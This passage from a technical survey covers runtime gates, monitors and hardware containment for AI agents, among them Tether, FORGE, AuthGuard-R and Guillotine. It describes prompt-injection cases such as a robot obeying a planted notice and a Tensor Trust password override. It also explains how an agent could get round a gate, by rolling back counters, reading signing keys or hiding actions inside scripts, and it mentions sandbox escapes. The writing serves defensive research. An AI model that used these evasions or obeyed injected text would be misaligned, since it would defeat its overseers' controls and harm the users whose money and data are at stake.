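If the total is in a file that the agent can write to, the agent can set it to zero after the second payment, perhaps following instructions on a web page. The gate will then sign the third payment even though its code works correctly. Encrypting the file does not solve the problem, because the agent can still replace it with an older copy, just as an attacker can roll back a trusted counter in SGX. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) prove in *AuthGuard-R* that nobody can reuse an old authorisation at their gate, but only if the gate's records cannot be rolled back. They say this requires stable storage, a counter that only goes up, or a checkpoint on a trusted remote machine. The clock needs protection too, since an agent that can move the date forward can get a new daily allowance.

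An agent can bypass the gate if it can read the signing key and sign its own orders, or if the payment service also accepts a password saved in the agent's browser. Many services do not verify signatures, so for these the gate can hold the login credential instead. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built FORGE (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026), which can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so the agent never has the credential.

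Requests that arrive at the same time can exceed the daily limit even if the gate checks each one. Suppose the total is 400 euros and two more requests for 400 arrive together. If the gate reads the total for both before it updates the total for either, each payment appears to bring it to 800, so the gate approves both and the real total reaches 1,200. The gate therefore has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. It should also save the new total before it signs a payment. If it crashes after saving but before signing, the agent loses 400 euros of its allowance for the day. If it signed first, a crash before saving could let the agent overspend.

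### Safe actions that nobody authorised

Chepuri and Srivastava apply these steps to robots. In their example, a hospital robot must take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the route treats the notice as an instruction. The robot takes the medicine to Station 103, which is the wrong place, but it doesn't hit anything or exceed a speed limit on the way, so a checker for physical safety would not stop it.

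Their design therefore has two independent gates, and the robot acts only if both accept. The safety gate checks whether an action is physically acceptable. The authorisation gate compares the action with a mission that the operator has signed, which lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, an expiry time and a unique mission number. Every value in a proposed action carries a label for its origin, such as operator, trusted sensor, camera or model output, so text from a camera cannot change the destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new version of the mission.

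Some actions need more than one signature. Entering a restricted area may require a supervisor's approval, and handling hazardous material may require approval from several people. The gate works out the risk rating from the standard form, so the model cannot lower the rating by describing the action more mildly.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that to get an action outside the signed mission past the authorisation gate, an attacker must forge a signature or find two missions with the same hash, both of which are infeasible with standard cryptography. However, the proof assumes that the code comparing the action with the mission is correct. The gate also relies on the standard form describing the action accurately and on the robot's position estimate being right. If the estimate places the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room.

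Chepuri and Srivastava tested a prototype of about 1,800 lines of Python, without a robot or a simulator. They wrote eleven unauthorised actions that were physically safe, so that a safety gate alone would accept them. The safety gate alone did accept all eleven, while the two gates together refused them all and accepted seven legitimate actions.

In another 240 trials, text from an untrusted source included false instructions to change the mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 86 of 120. The gate refused all 109 of the resulting actions. This is limited evidence for the design, because a model was counted as following the instructions only if its output changed a protected field, and the gate compares those same fields, so any correct implementation would have refused every one. The large difference between the two models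 is stronger support, because it means that changing the model can greatly change how often the robot needs the gate.

During development, the gate approved a return to base that came from an injected instruction. The mission should have allowed the robot to return only when its battery was low, but nobody had written this condition into the policy. After the researchers added it, the gate refused the same action.

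### Commands that hide their effects

A standard form works for payments and deliveries because the request names the payee or the destination. But many agents work through a shell, a text interface for running programs. A request to run `report.py` does not show which files the program will read or where it will send them. A gate could run the program to find out, but by then the program may have already sent the data.

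*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by running each command in a temporary layer on top of the file system, where its changes don't affect the real files. A tracing tool records what the command asks the operating system to do. Tether translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions of eleven kinds, including read, copy, upload and gaining administrator rights. A policy engine checks the sequence, and Tether then applies the changes to the real files or discards them. Network requests cannot all wait until the command finishes, because the command may need the replies. A proxy therefore holds each request while Tether checks the record up to that point, then forwards or drops it.

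Tether's stored state consists mainly of labels. In the example policy, these rank data as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. Each file has a label, and so does the agent, whose label rises to that of the most sensitive data it has read. A copied file takes at least the label of the original. The agent may upload a file to an outside site only if

max(*τ*, *σ*) ≤ Public,

where *τ* is the agent's label and *σ* is the file's.

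Suppose the agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second because the copy changed the report's label. As with the running total of payments, the decision depends on the agent's earlier actions. Tether would still refuse the second upload if the agent had copied the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy inherits the inventory's label.

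System calls don't show what a program does with data in its own memory. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether therefore treats the second as containing information from the first, even if the script wrote only the date. This causes some unnecessary refusals, but it keeps Tether from missing a flow between files it tracks.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For the 24-rule policy in their tests, they proved seven properties that hold for any sequence of abstract actions, however long. One is that Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network. Another is that an agent that has read Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data cannot then gain administrator rights. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step.

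The proofs begin with the abstract actions, so they do not cover the translation from system calls. If Tether fails to record a copy, the policy engine will apply a correct rule to a wrong label. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating scripts that moved data by many different routes and comparing Tether's record with the known answer. They also had an AI agent try to steal files or change protected ones. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed the gaps. One early gap concerned hard links, which give a file a second name.

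The researchers then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks whose actions it could trace and model. They also tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. It stopped 91.6% of the same attacks with its default rules and 89.2% with Tether's policy. Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because they didn't appear on the command line.

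The perfect score leaves out many cases. Tether does not yet follow data through databases or background processes, although it can block both entirely. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require a model to read the content. For example, an agent could plant a flaw in code it has permission to edit without breaking any rule about files or network addresses.

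### Simulating a script before running it

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that writes and runs scripts for ARTIQ, the software that controls a physics experiment at Duke University. The experiment traps a calcium ion together with a charged molecule. The agent's mistakes could damage the apparatus, and a disposable copy of the file system would not protect it. Every tool call therefore goes through a filter, which forwards the call only if it has an authorisation token. Each token is valid for one call with specific contents, and two simultaneous calls cannot share it.

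A script must pass two checks to get a token automatically. The filter first searches the script's text for forbidden constructs, such as commands that start other programs. It then runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer, which lists every operation the script would perform on the equipment. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits the operator has set for that device, and blocks the script if any value is outside them. It also blocks any script that uses a device without configured limits and refers it to a person, who can issue a token by hand.

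The simulation covers only one possible path through the experiment. Its model of the light detector always returns a count of zero, so a script that raised a voltage only after detecting light would look harmless. The filter searches for obvious cases of this, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a script could express the same logic indirectly. Simulating every path quickly becomes impractical, because 30 measurements with two outcomes each produce more than a billion paths.

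The filter can also let through scripts that break its current limits. After a script passes, the filter stores its hash so that an identical script can run again without a new simulation. If the operator later tightens a limit, the old approval remains valid until the operator cancels it. Wang and colleagues chose this because repeating all the simulations after every change would take too long, but safety then depends on someone remembering to cancel old approvals.

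The filter's designers built it for an agent that makes mistakes or picks up misleading text from a log, not for one that tries to cause damage. They then dropped this assumption and attacked their own system with 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests of the surrounding software, to find out where the protection ends and what to strengthen next. They do not claim that the filter can withstand a determined attacker. The initial deployment also kept a separate route for running code outside the filter, so it did not fully meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

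The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has a simpler protection. The agent has no interface to the oven, so the agent's ordinary tools cannot switch it on, whatever the filter approves.

### Judging text by what influenced it

A gate can easily check the recipient of an email to a supplier, but not the body. FORGE checks what may have influenced the body and largely avoids interpreting the text itself. It records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Before an action takes place, FORGE follows the arrows backwards from it and applies rules written in Datalog, a language for logical queries.

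Under one rule, FORGE refuses an email to an outside recipient if the email's history includes both untrusted input and sensitive data. For example, an agent might read a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction, then open an internal file and try to send an email. The graph shows both the document and the file in the email's history, so FORGE refuses the email without having to recognise the hidden instruction. In a small test of this kind, an agent with only a written warning in its prompt sent out the secret data in all five trials, while an agent with FORGE did so in none.

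Palumbo and colleagues argue that their system, FORGE, enforces its policy as long as it intercepts every relevant action and records the relevant events correctly. They base this argument on the system's design and don't give a machine-checked proof. FORGE intercepts actions at particular points in the agent's software, such as the function that calls tools, so a program that opens its own network connection can bypass it. FORGE's rules can also use a classifier to judge the text itself, but the verdict then depends on the classifier being right.

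The graph also has to include dependencies that may not exist, because nobody can tell which earlier message led a language model to write a given sentence. FORGE therefore treats each new message as dependent on everything in the model's conversation history. After an agent reads one untrusted web page, everything it writes in the rest of that conversation is suspect.

A policy that refuses all important actions once the agent has read untrusted content is very restrictive. Palumbo and colleagues compared it with their own policy on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain hostile instructions. Their policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its recipient or target came from. It can therefore allow a payment that the user requested even if the agent has since read an untrusted page. All the agents in the table also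 had the user's request repeated to them after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Refuse after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check each action's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Checking the origin of each action gave almost the same protection and nearly doubled the number of completed tasks. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the harmful call. Excluding these lowers the origin policy's attack success rate from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in this test.

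### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Even with the better policy, the agent failed about a quarter of the ordinary tasks that it could complete without a gate. An operator might accept that failure rate for an agent with access to a bank account but not for one that books meeting rooms.

Tether refused an action in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of these, the agent tried to edit a protected file although the task didn't require it, sometimes while installing software. Another 17 involved reading secret files, often because the agent searched a whole disk for a word, which opened every file. The remaining seven involved internet addresses that the task had not listed. Many of the refusals were therefore correct under the policy, and Sistla and colleagues suggest that the gate could prompt the user in such cases.

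Auto Mode refused 9.7% of the harmless runs with its default rules but 3.5% with Tether's policy, slightly fewer than Tether itself refused. Sistla and colleagues refined Tether's policy on runs from the benchmarks, so Tether might well refuse more harmless runs in an unfamiliar setting. They note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years to develop.

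Attacks are rare, so even a low rate of false refusals can make most alarms false. If one run in a thousand is an attack, a gate with Tether's rates would stop that attack and about 47 harmless runs. A person who receives 48 alarms, only one of them real, may start approving the refused actions without looking.

AuthGuard-R accepted all seven legitimate actions in its test, but seven is too few to show much about how often it would refuse legitimate actions in everyday use. Even with a true refusal rate of 30%, it would accept all seven about 8% of the time (0.7⁷).

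An agent can sometimes complete a task after a refusal. In tests with simulated airline and retail customers, FORGE enforced the company's rules on bookings and refunds and told the agent why it refused an action. Averaged over three models, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. Some refusals blocked mistaken actions, which the agents could then correct.

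FORGE also enforced an approval rule in a system of agents that look up drug side effects. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, and all 15 answers were still correct. After a refusal, the agents requested approval and tried again, which increased the average time per trial from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

Retries take much longer than the checks. With 32 agents working at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. But with the origin policy, the average AgentDojo run lengthened from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. The median rose only about 6%, which suggests that a few runs became much longer.

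### What is in hardware today

All four gates are ordinary software. The "hardware" in the title of Wang and colleagues' paper is the equipment their filter protects. Chepuri and Srivastava say that a small, deterministic gate would be easier to isolate in hardware, and that a security chip could hold the robot's identity, but they have built neither.

| | Main trusted parts | Proof or other evidence | Hardware anchor | Time | Legitimate work refused |
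|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Linux kernel, tracing, file layer, network proxy, translation into actions, Lean | Machine-checked proof of seven policy properties | None | No figure, but tracing slowed the tests | 4.7% of harmless runs |
| FORGE | Interception code, event graph, policy engine | Argument from the design | None | Median under 1 ms per decision | Completed tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% on AgentDojo |
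| AuthGuard-R | Mission compiler, both gates, records, clock, keys, position estimate | Proof on paper that assumes correct code | Only suggested | Not measured | 0 of 7 actions |
| Trapped-ion filter | Filter, simulator, device limits, operator | Tests with hostile scripts | None | One simulation per new script | Refers scripts with unlisted devices to a person |

The payment gate would be fairly easy to move to a separate processor. It needs a few fields, a running total, a clock and a key, and the agent's machine would only have to send it requests. If the payment service required evidence of which program had signed an order, the processor could also provide attestation.

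Moving Tether to a separate processor would be much harder. The processor could protect the policy engine and the labels, but the engine would still get the list of actions to check from the agent's machine. An agent that took control of that machine's kernel could leave an upload off the list.

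## Which rules a small checker can enforce

Even a gate that intercepts every action and keeps its memory out of the agent's reach can enforce only certain kinds of rule. An operator might want an office agent to follow these four:

- Send nothing after reading a secret file.
- Answer every request eventually.
- Let the output reveal nothing about the secret.
- Do not mislead the user.

A monitor with one bit of memory can enforce the first. The other three are harder, each for a different reason.

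### Monitors that can only halt the agent

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and reference monitors are examples. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens.

The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself, regardless of what the program might do in other runs. The monitor also has no information about future steps. If the steps so far break the rule, it must stop the program even if a later step could repair the violation, because the program might end before reaching that step. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, since otherwise it would never stop that run. An enforceable rule must therefore be a safety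 property, which means that any run that breaks the rule has done so by some step, and no continuation from there can satisfy it.

Schneider's monitor for a rule like the first one has two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may do anything. Reading a file moves it to "file read", and the monitor then halts the program at any attempt to send. Defining "send" is the difficult part. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the monitor must recognise them all. An agent without access to email may still send a secret by fetching a web page whose address contains it.

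Some safety properties need memory that grows over time. To enforce "never use an order number twice", a monitor has to store every number it has seen, which a small chip cannot do forever. If order numbers must also increase, storing the highest one is enough.

Halting a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent it, since time keeps passing. A drone that must stay above ten metres poses the same problem, because it falls when its software stops.

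The rule "answer every request eventually" is a liveness property, so it is outside Schneider's class. A checker cannot enforce it by halting a slow agent, because a halted agent never answers.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) considers monitors that can also suppress single actions and insert their own. To enforce a rule, such a monitor's output must always obey the rule (soundness), and a run that already obeys the rule must keep its meaning (transparency). Without transparency, a monitor that suppresses everything would count as enforcing almost any rule.

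Much of an editing monitor's extra power comes from its ability to delay actions. Suppose every payment needs an entry in an audit log, and the agent usually pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to stop it at the payment, because the agent might never write the entry. An editing monitor can hold the payment back, report to the agent that it went through, and release both actions once the agent writes the entry. Databases handle transactions similarly.

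In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same researchers proved that this method works for renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes (the run up to some step) obey it. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. The monitor must also be able to decide whether any given finite run obeys the rule, and the rule must allow doing nothing.

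The audit rule qualifies if the agent always completes one payment's entry before making the next payment. If payments overlap so that at every moment some payment lacks an entry, a monitor that has to preserve the order of actions never reaches a point where it can release them, even though every payment eventually gets its entry. A continuous stream of overlapping requests causes the same problem for the rule "answer every request eventually".

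The monitor can, however, insert a reply. With a clock and its own connection to the user, it could report after an hour that the agent has not completed the request. This enforces the stricter rule that every request gets some answer within an hour. The monitor cannot insert a good answer, because writing one may take the agent's abilities. A fallback controller also inserts actions, which works because braking commands are simple enough for a verified program to produce.

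Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot fake every action. It cannot pretend to send an email, let the program act on the reply, and then decide whether to send the email, because there is no reply until the email is sent. It also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have.

### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose an agent that has read an employee's salary tells a colleague that a meeting starts at three. Whether this reveals anything about the salary depends on what the agent would have written if the salary had been different. If it writes "three" for salaries below 50,000 euros and "four" for higher ones, anyone who knows the code learns which group the employee is in. If it would have written "three" whatever the salary, the message reveals nothing. The record of this run is the same in both cases, so a monitor cannot tell them apart.

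For an agent that always gives the same output for the same inputs, the third rule is

out(*x*, *s*) = out(*x*, *s′*)

for every public input *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*. For a model that chooses its words partly at random, the probabilities of the outputs have to match instead. Either way, the rule concerns the whole set of possible runs.

Schneider also notes that ruling out more runs can never break a safety property but can break a rule about information flow. For example, if a gate refuses any message containing a secret four-digit PIN, an attacker who gets the agent to send each of the 10,000 possible PINs in a separate message learns the PIN from the one message the gate refuses.

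A monitor can instead enforce a stricter safety property that implies the rule, such as "send nothing after reading a secret file." If the agent sends nothing after reading the file, nothing it sends can depend on the contents. But an agent that has read the salary also can't send the meeting time. Tether's labels and FORGE's event graph are finer approximations of this kind, so they also block some harmless actions.

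### Comparing an agent with one that cannot be hijacked

Forbidding all influence from untrusted text would make many agents useless. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has to use the amount on the invoice. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which the planner fixes before they read any untrusted text. The reference agent treats untrusted text as data and never obeys instructions hidden in it. The real agent may obey them, and the attacker chooses which ones and when.

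Dongol defines three tests.

- **Relative integrity** concerns hijacking. If an attacker can influence what the real agent does, some untrusted text must be able to make the reference agent do the same things in the same order, given the same trusted inputs.
- **Relative security** concerns leaks. Any secret that the real agent can leak must be one that the reference agent can leak too.
- **Relative robustness** requires integrity, and also requires the reference agent to reproduce each leak in runs that have the same effects.

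Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice includes an instruction to change the payee to Mallory and the agent obeys, the agent still passes the integrity test, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her as payee. Preventing this requires changing the plan, which lets the invoice determine the payee. If the agent also obeys an instruction in the invoice to pay Mallory another £1,000 or to delete Bob's email, it fails the test, because no invoice can make the reference agent pay twice or delete an email.

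The table gives the verdicts for some common defences, each applied to a small example agent.

| Defence | No new leaks | No hijacking | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock tools only after untrusted reads | No | No | No |
| Allow only listed web addresses | Yes | No | No |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No | No |
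| Give untrusted text only to a second model without tools | No | Yes | No |
| The same, but block answers computed from secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User approves the use of a tool | No | No | No |
| User approves the exact call | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An address list fails the hijacking test because an injected instruction can still make the agent fetch a permitted page that its plan never uses. The second model can copy private notes into an answer the agent was already going to send. When a user approves a tool in general, an injected call can use up that approval. The verdict on marking text is strict because Dongol assumes a model that obeys injected instructions even when they are marked. Marking may still reduce successful attacks in practice.

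The game Tensor Trust shows why the robustness test is needed. Players protect an account with a prompt that tells a model to grant access only to someone who enters a secret code. Entering "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts, which had 36 different codes. Dongol placed a secret record behind each account and replayed the model's recorded answers. The gate passed each of the first two tests when they were applied separately, because an honest user who enters the right code gets the same record. It failed the third because this one input obtained all 43 records, and no single input could do that with the reference agent. The flaw was fixed by having ordinary software compare the input with the secret code. Dongol selected these 43 accounts because the attack worked on them, so they do not indicate how common the flaw is.

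These tests compare many runs, so a monitor can't apply them while the agent is working. Dongol applies them beforehand, mostly through machine-checked proofs about simplified descriptions of the agents. The runtime monitor can then be very simple. For the first row of the table, it only has to withdraw certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text, much like Schneider's two-state monitor. Dongol proves that this works for every plan in the language he studies, no matter which injected instructions the model obeys, as long as the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call and no later input restores them.

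The protection can also block legitimate work, since an agent that loses its payment tool when it reads an invoice can't pay that invoice. A list of approved payees permits the payment but doesn't stop an injection from making the agent pay a listed company twice. The proofs also cover only agents that fix their plan in advance, while many agents choose each step after reading the previous result. Dongol leaves out the timing of actions, and a mistake in the plan does not count as a violation.

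### When the rule is about meaning

Whether a statement misleads depends on what the reader already believes and concludes from it, and the record of the agent's actions shows neither. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, which could serve as a formal version of "do not mislead the user". However, true claims can also mislead, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of a genuine photograph presented out of context. The definition also rules out false statements that mislead nobody, such as a sentence in a novel.

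A small checker can enforce parts of the rule. For example, it could require every figure in an agent's report to match the log of the simulation that produced it. This would have caught several of the wrong results that agents reported in Metere's test, but it would not catch a report that quotes the right figures and draws the wrong conclusion from them.

To apply a rule about meaning or intent, a checker has to understand language and a good deal about the world. Only large learned models can do this, but nobody can verify them completely, and hostile text may fool them as easily as it fools the agent. A checker small enough to verify therefore has to use a cruder rule. The benchmark runs that Tether could not judge without a model to read the content suggest that cruder rules leave a substantial gap.

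*The Verification Gap*, a forum post, goes further and claims that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee. The speed check on a robot arm shows that this isn't true in general. The post also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But a gate judges each action as the agent proposes it, so it doesn't need to predict a program's behaviour. The claim about complexity is more plausible for rules about meaning.

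Designers can sometimes reduce the model's role. In one of Dongol's examples, a customer support agent must check a customer's credentials before revealing an order. In the repaired design, the model only extracts the credential from the customer's email, and ordinary code compares it with the stored one. The model may still extract the wrong text, but a single email can no longer open the orders of two customers with different credentials.

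### The dispute over provable safety

Another way out of the dilemma is to make the agent prove that its action is safe. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. In this approach, a program carries a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and takes little computation, so a small trusted checker can accept work from a very capable AI that nobody trusts.

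Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce proof requirements. Graphics processors would run only programs with valid proofs, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. They expect that AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code that is easier to verify, so the most powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks. They argue that this approach is the only way to guarantee control, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

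*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a related approach that combines a formal model of the relevant part of the world with a formal safety specification. Dickson describes one goal as proving that the risk of harm from a given DNA sequence stays below a chosen limit.

Both proposals keep the checker small by moving the difficulty into the specification, where somebody has to define harm exactly. Dickson argues that the approach fails at this step for the threats that matter most. He notes that a leading cell simulation in 2022 modelled 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, whereas predicting the effects of a new virus would mean simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. The starting data are also missing. A Google project mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of storage.

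He also argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical objects. Engineers verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the code would leave the rest. Anyone who receives a proof about a machine also has to establish that the machine in front of them is the one the proof is about.

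One reader replied that Dickson had chosen an unreasonably hard version of the problem. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens does not require simulating the human body. In the discussion below the essay, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He said engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. His main aim is to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that a system never leaks its cryptographic keys.

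Another participant in that discussion accepted that a program could come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But he saw no way even to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. This seems to me the most serious objection to the larger proposals, because better theorem provers would not remove it.

AI has made proofs easier to produce, including those for Tether. Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving but doubted that it would soon help with modelling and specification. Tether fits this pattern, since its early gaps were in the translation step, which its proofs did not cover. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to build verified software tools but does not regard them as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

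### Which objections apply to a few hard limits

A much more modest claim is that a small checker can guarantee a few hard limits, such as a maximum speed for a robot arm or a daily total for payments. Dickson's argument about complexity mostly doesn't apply to this claim, because checking a speed against a fixed limit requires no model of the human body. Choosing the limit is still difficult, since a quarter of a metre per second may be harmless for an arm that holds a plastic tray and dangerous for one that holds a needle.

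His argument about missing data is also weaker here, because a payment gate needs only its own running total. It is stronger for a limit such as "stay two metres away from people", which depends on sensors that the agent and the checker may share. The argument that AI help will come too late does not apply, because people can already write proofs about programs this small.

A proof can establish that the checker never passes on a command above the speed limit, but it can't guarantee the arm's actual speed, which also depends on the motor and its control electronics. Engineers can measure how well these follow commands, which gives them evidence about the arm's speed but not a proof.

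A hard limit is still useful despite the objection about harm elsewhere, but the objection does narrow what the limit achieves. An agent that sends a fraudster 900 euros every day never exceeds a daily limit of 1,000. The gate cannot recognise the fraud, but the operator can still calculate the largest possible loss.

Dickson's point about identifying the machine applies fully here. A buyer who receives a proof about a speed limiter cannot tell by looking at the chip whether its circuits match the proof, or whether the motor has a second cable that bypasses the chip.

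## Separate cores, buses and gatekeepers in hardware

If the agent's computer has only one route to the outside and the checker sits on that route, the agent cannot act without the checker, even if it takes over every program on its own side. This extends the interposition principle from the checker's own resources to everything the agent does. Hardware designers have put this kind of boundary around a whole computer, between groups of processor cores, around each part of a chip, and around an AI accelerator (a processor built for AI calculations, such as a GPU).

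### Releasing only correctly computed output

*Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, an architecture for computers whose processor, memory and peripherals may all contain bugs or backdoors. A small pluggable device called the Sentry bridges a physical gap between the computer and its external interfaces, so all output has to pass through it. Even a tiny hardware fault can matter. If a processor multiplies just one pair of 64-bit numbers wrongly, an attacker who knows the pair can break any RSA key on that machine with a single chosen message.

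The processor sends the Sentry its output together with a running record of how it computed that output, including the result of each instruction. The Sentry repeats the calculations and compares its results with the record. This is much easier than running the program without the record. Suppose a program multiplies two numbers, adds 5 to the product and doubles the sum. The processor has to do these steps in order, but the Sentry already has the claimed result of each one, so it can check all three at the same time. If the product is wrong, the first check fails even if the other two pass. The Sentry can therefore run at half the processor's clock speed and almost keep up.

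The Sentry must also check that each step used the right values, because the processor could fetch an altered or outdated value from memory. Each block of memory has a keyed checksum and a counter, and a tree of further checksums covers the counters. The Sentry keeps the root of this tree, so an old block with its old checksum no longer matches. A trusted loader verifies that an approved party signed the program. Output waits in a buffer until the checks finish, which takes 56 nanoseconds on average. If a check fails, the output never leaves the buffer, so TrustGuard does not guarantee that the user gets a result.

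The prototype Sentry has 3,543 lines of hardware code, compared with 7,270 for Leon3, a simple processor, and 15,450 for BOOM, a faster one. Zhang and colleagues built the Sentry on an FPGA but measured the slowdown in simulation. With a 2 GHz processor and a 1 GHz Sentry that checks eight instructions at a time, the processor completed 15.2% fewer instructions per cycle on average, or 14.2% fewer with a faster link between the two. With a Sentry that checks only two at a time, it completed 41.6% fewer. The default arrangement used 41% more energy.

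TrustGuard would not stop an agent from doing harm. If the AI model is the signed program and it outputs a fraudulent payment, the Sentry releases the payment because it is the correct result of running that program. The design also covers only a single ordinary processor core, which is far too slow for a large model.

Zhang and colleagues also propose an extension, which they did not build, that would suit agents better. Most of a program would run unchecked, and the Sentry would verify only a short piece of trusted code that validates the result. For an agent, that code could be the payment gate with its daily limit. The gate could then run on the agent's untrusted machine, because a payment would get out only if the gate had really approved it.

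### Separate cores for the model and the hypervisor

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) move the boundary inside the computer, where the checker can examine what the model requests. They worry that a model could study its surroundings to escape. An ordinary hypervisor takes turns with its virtual machines on the same cores, and both leave traces in shared caches and other circuits. A virtual machine can use these traces to learn about the hypervisor.

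Guillotine has model cores and hypervisor cores with separate memory, and no bus leads from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, advance it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It also locks the memory that holds the model's code, so the model cannot write new programs for itself and run them.

A model core has no direct access to a GPU, disk or network card. It writes a request into a small region of shared memory and sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core, which reads the request, operates the device if the request is reasonable, and writes the result to the same region. Each such channel, called a port, gives access to one device. A filter limits the rate of interrupts so that the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor.

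A misbehaviour detector decides which behaviour is acceptable, but Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box. They sketch some candidates, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs or methods that alter its internal activity, but do not specify one. Yet the detector is inside the trusted computing base. The separate cores and buses therefore protect a component that nobody has designed, and if it is another learned model, hostile text may fool it too. The separation would still prevent the agent from switching the detector off or editing its logs.

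The response to an alarm depends on which of six isolation levels the system moves to:

1. **Standard:** the model can use its ports under the normal restrictions.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or logs more of them.
3. **Severed:** the model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it.
4. **Offline:** all cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables.
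5. **Decapitation:** the system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before a restart.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation.

The hypervisor can raise the isolation level by itself but cannot lower it. Three of the seven administrators can vote to raise it, but lowering it takes five. An agent would therefore have to win over five administrators to loosen its isolation, and the same number to prevent the others from tightening it, since any three honest administrators can do that. However, three corrupt administrators could shut the service down. The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if these stop.

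Nobody appears to have built Guillotine, and Mickens and colleagues report no measurements. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype with a similar aim, developed in response to recent cases of agents escaping their sandboxes, including at OpenAI. They place the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and use Arm's trusted execution environment to isolate the two from each other and from the host. The firmware allows the agent's virtual machine to share memory only with the supervisor's, so every file access and network connection goes through the supervisor.

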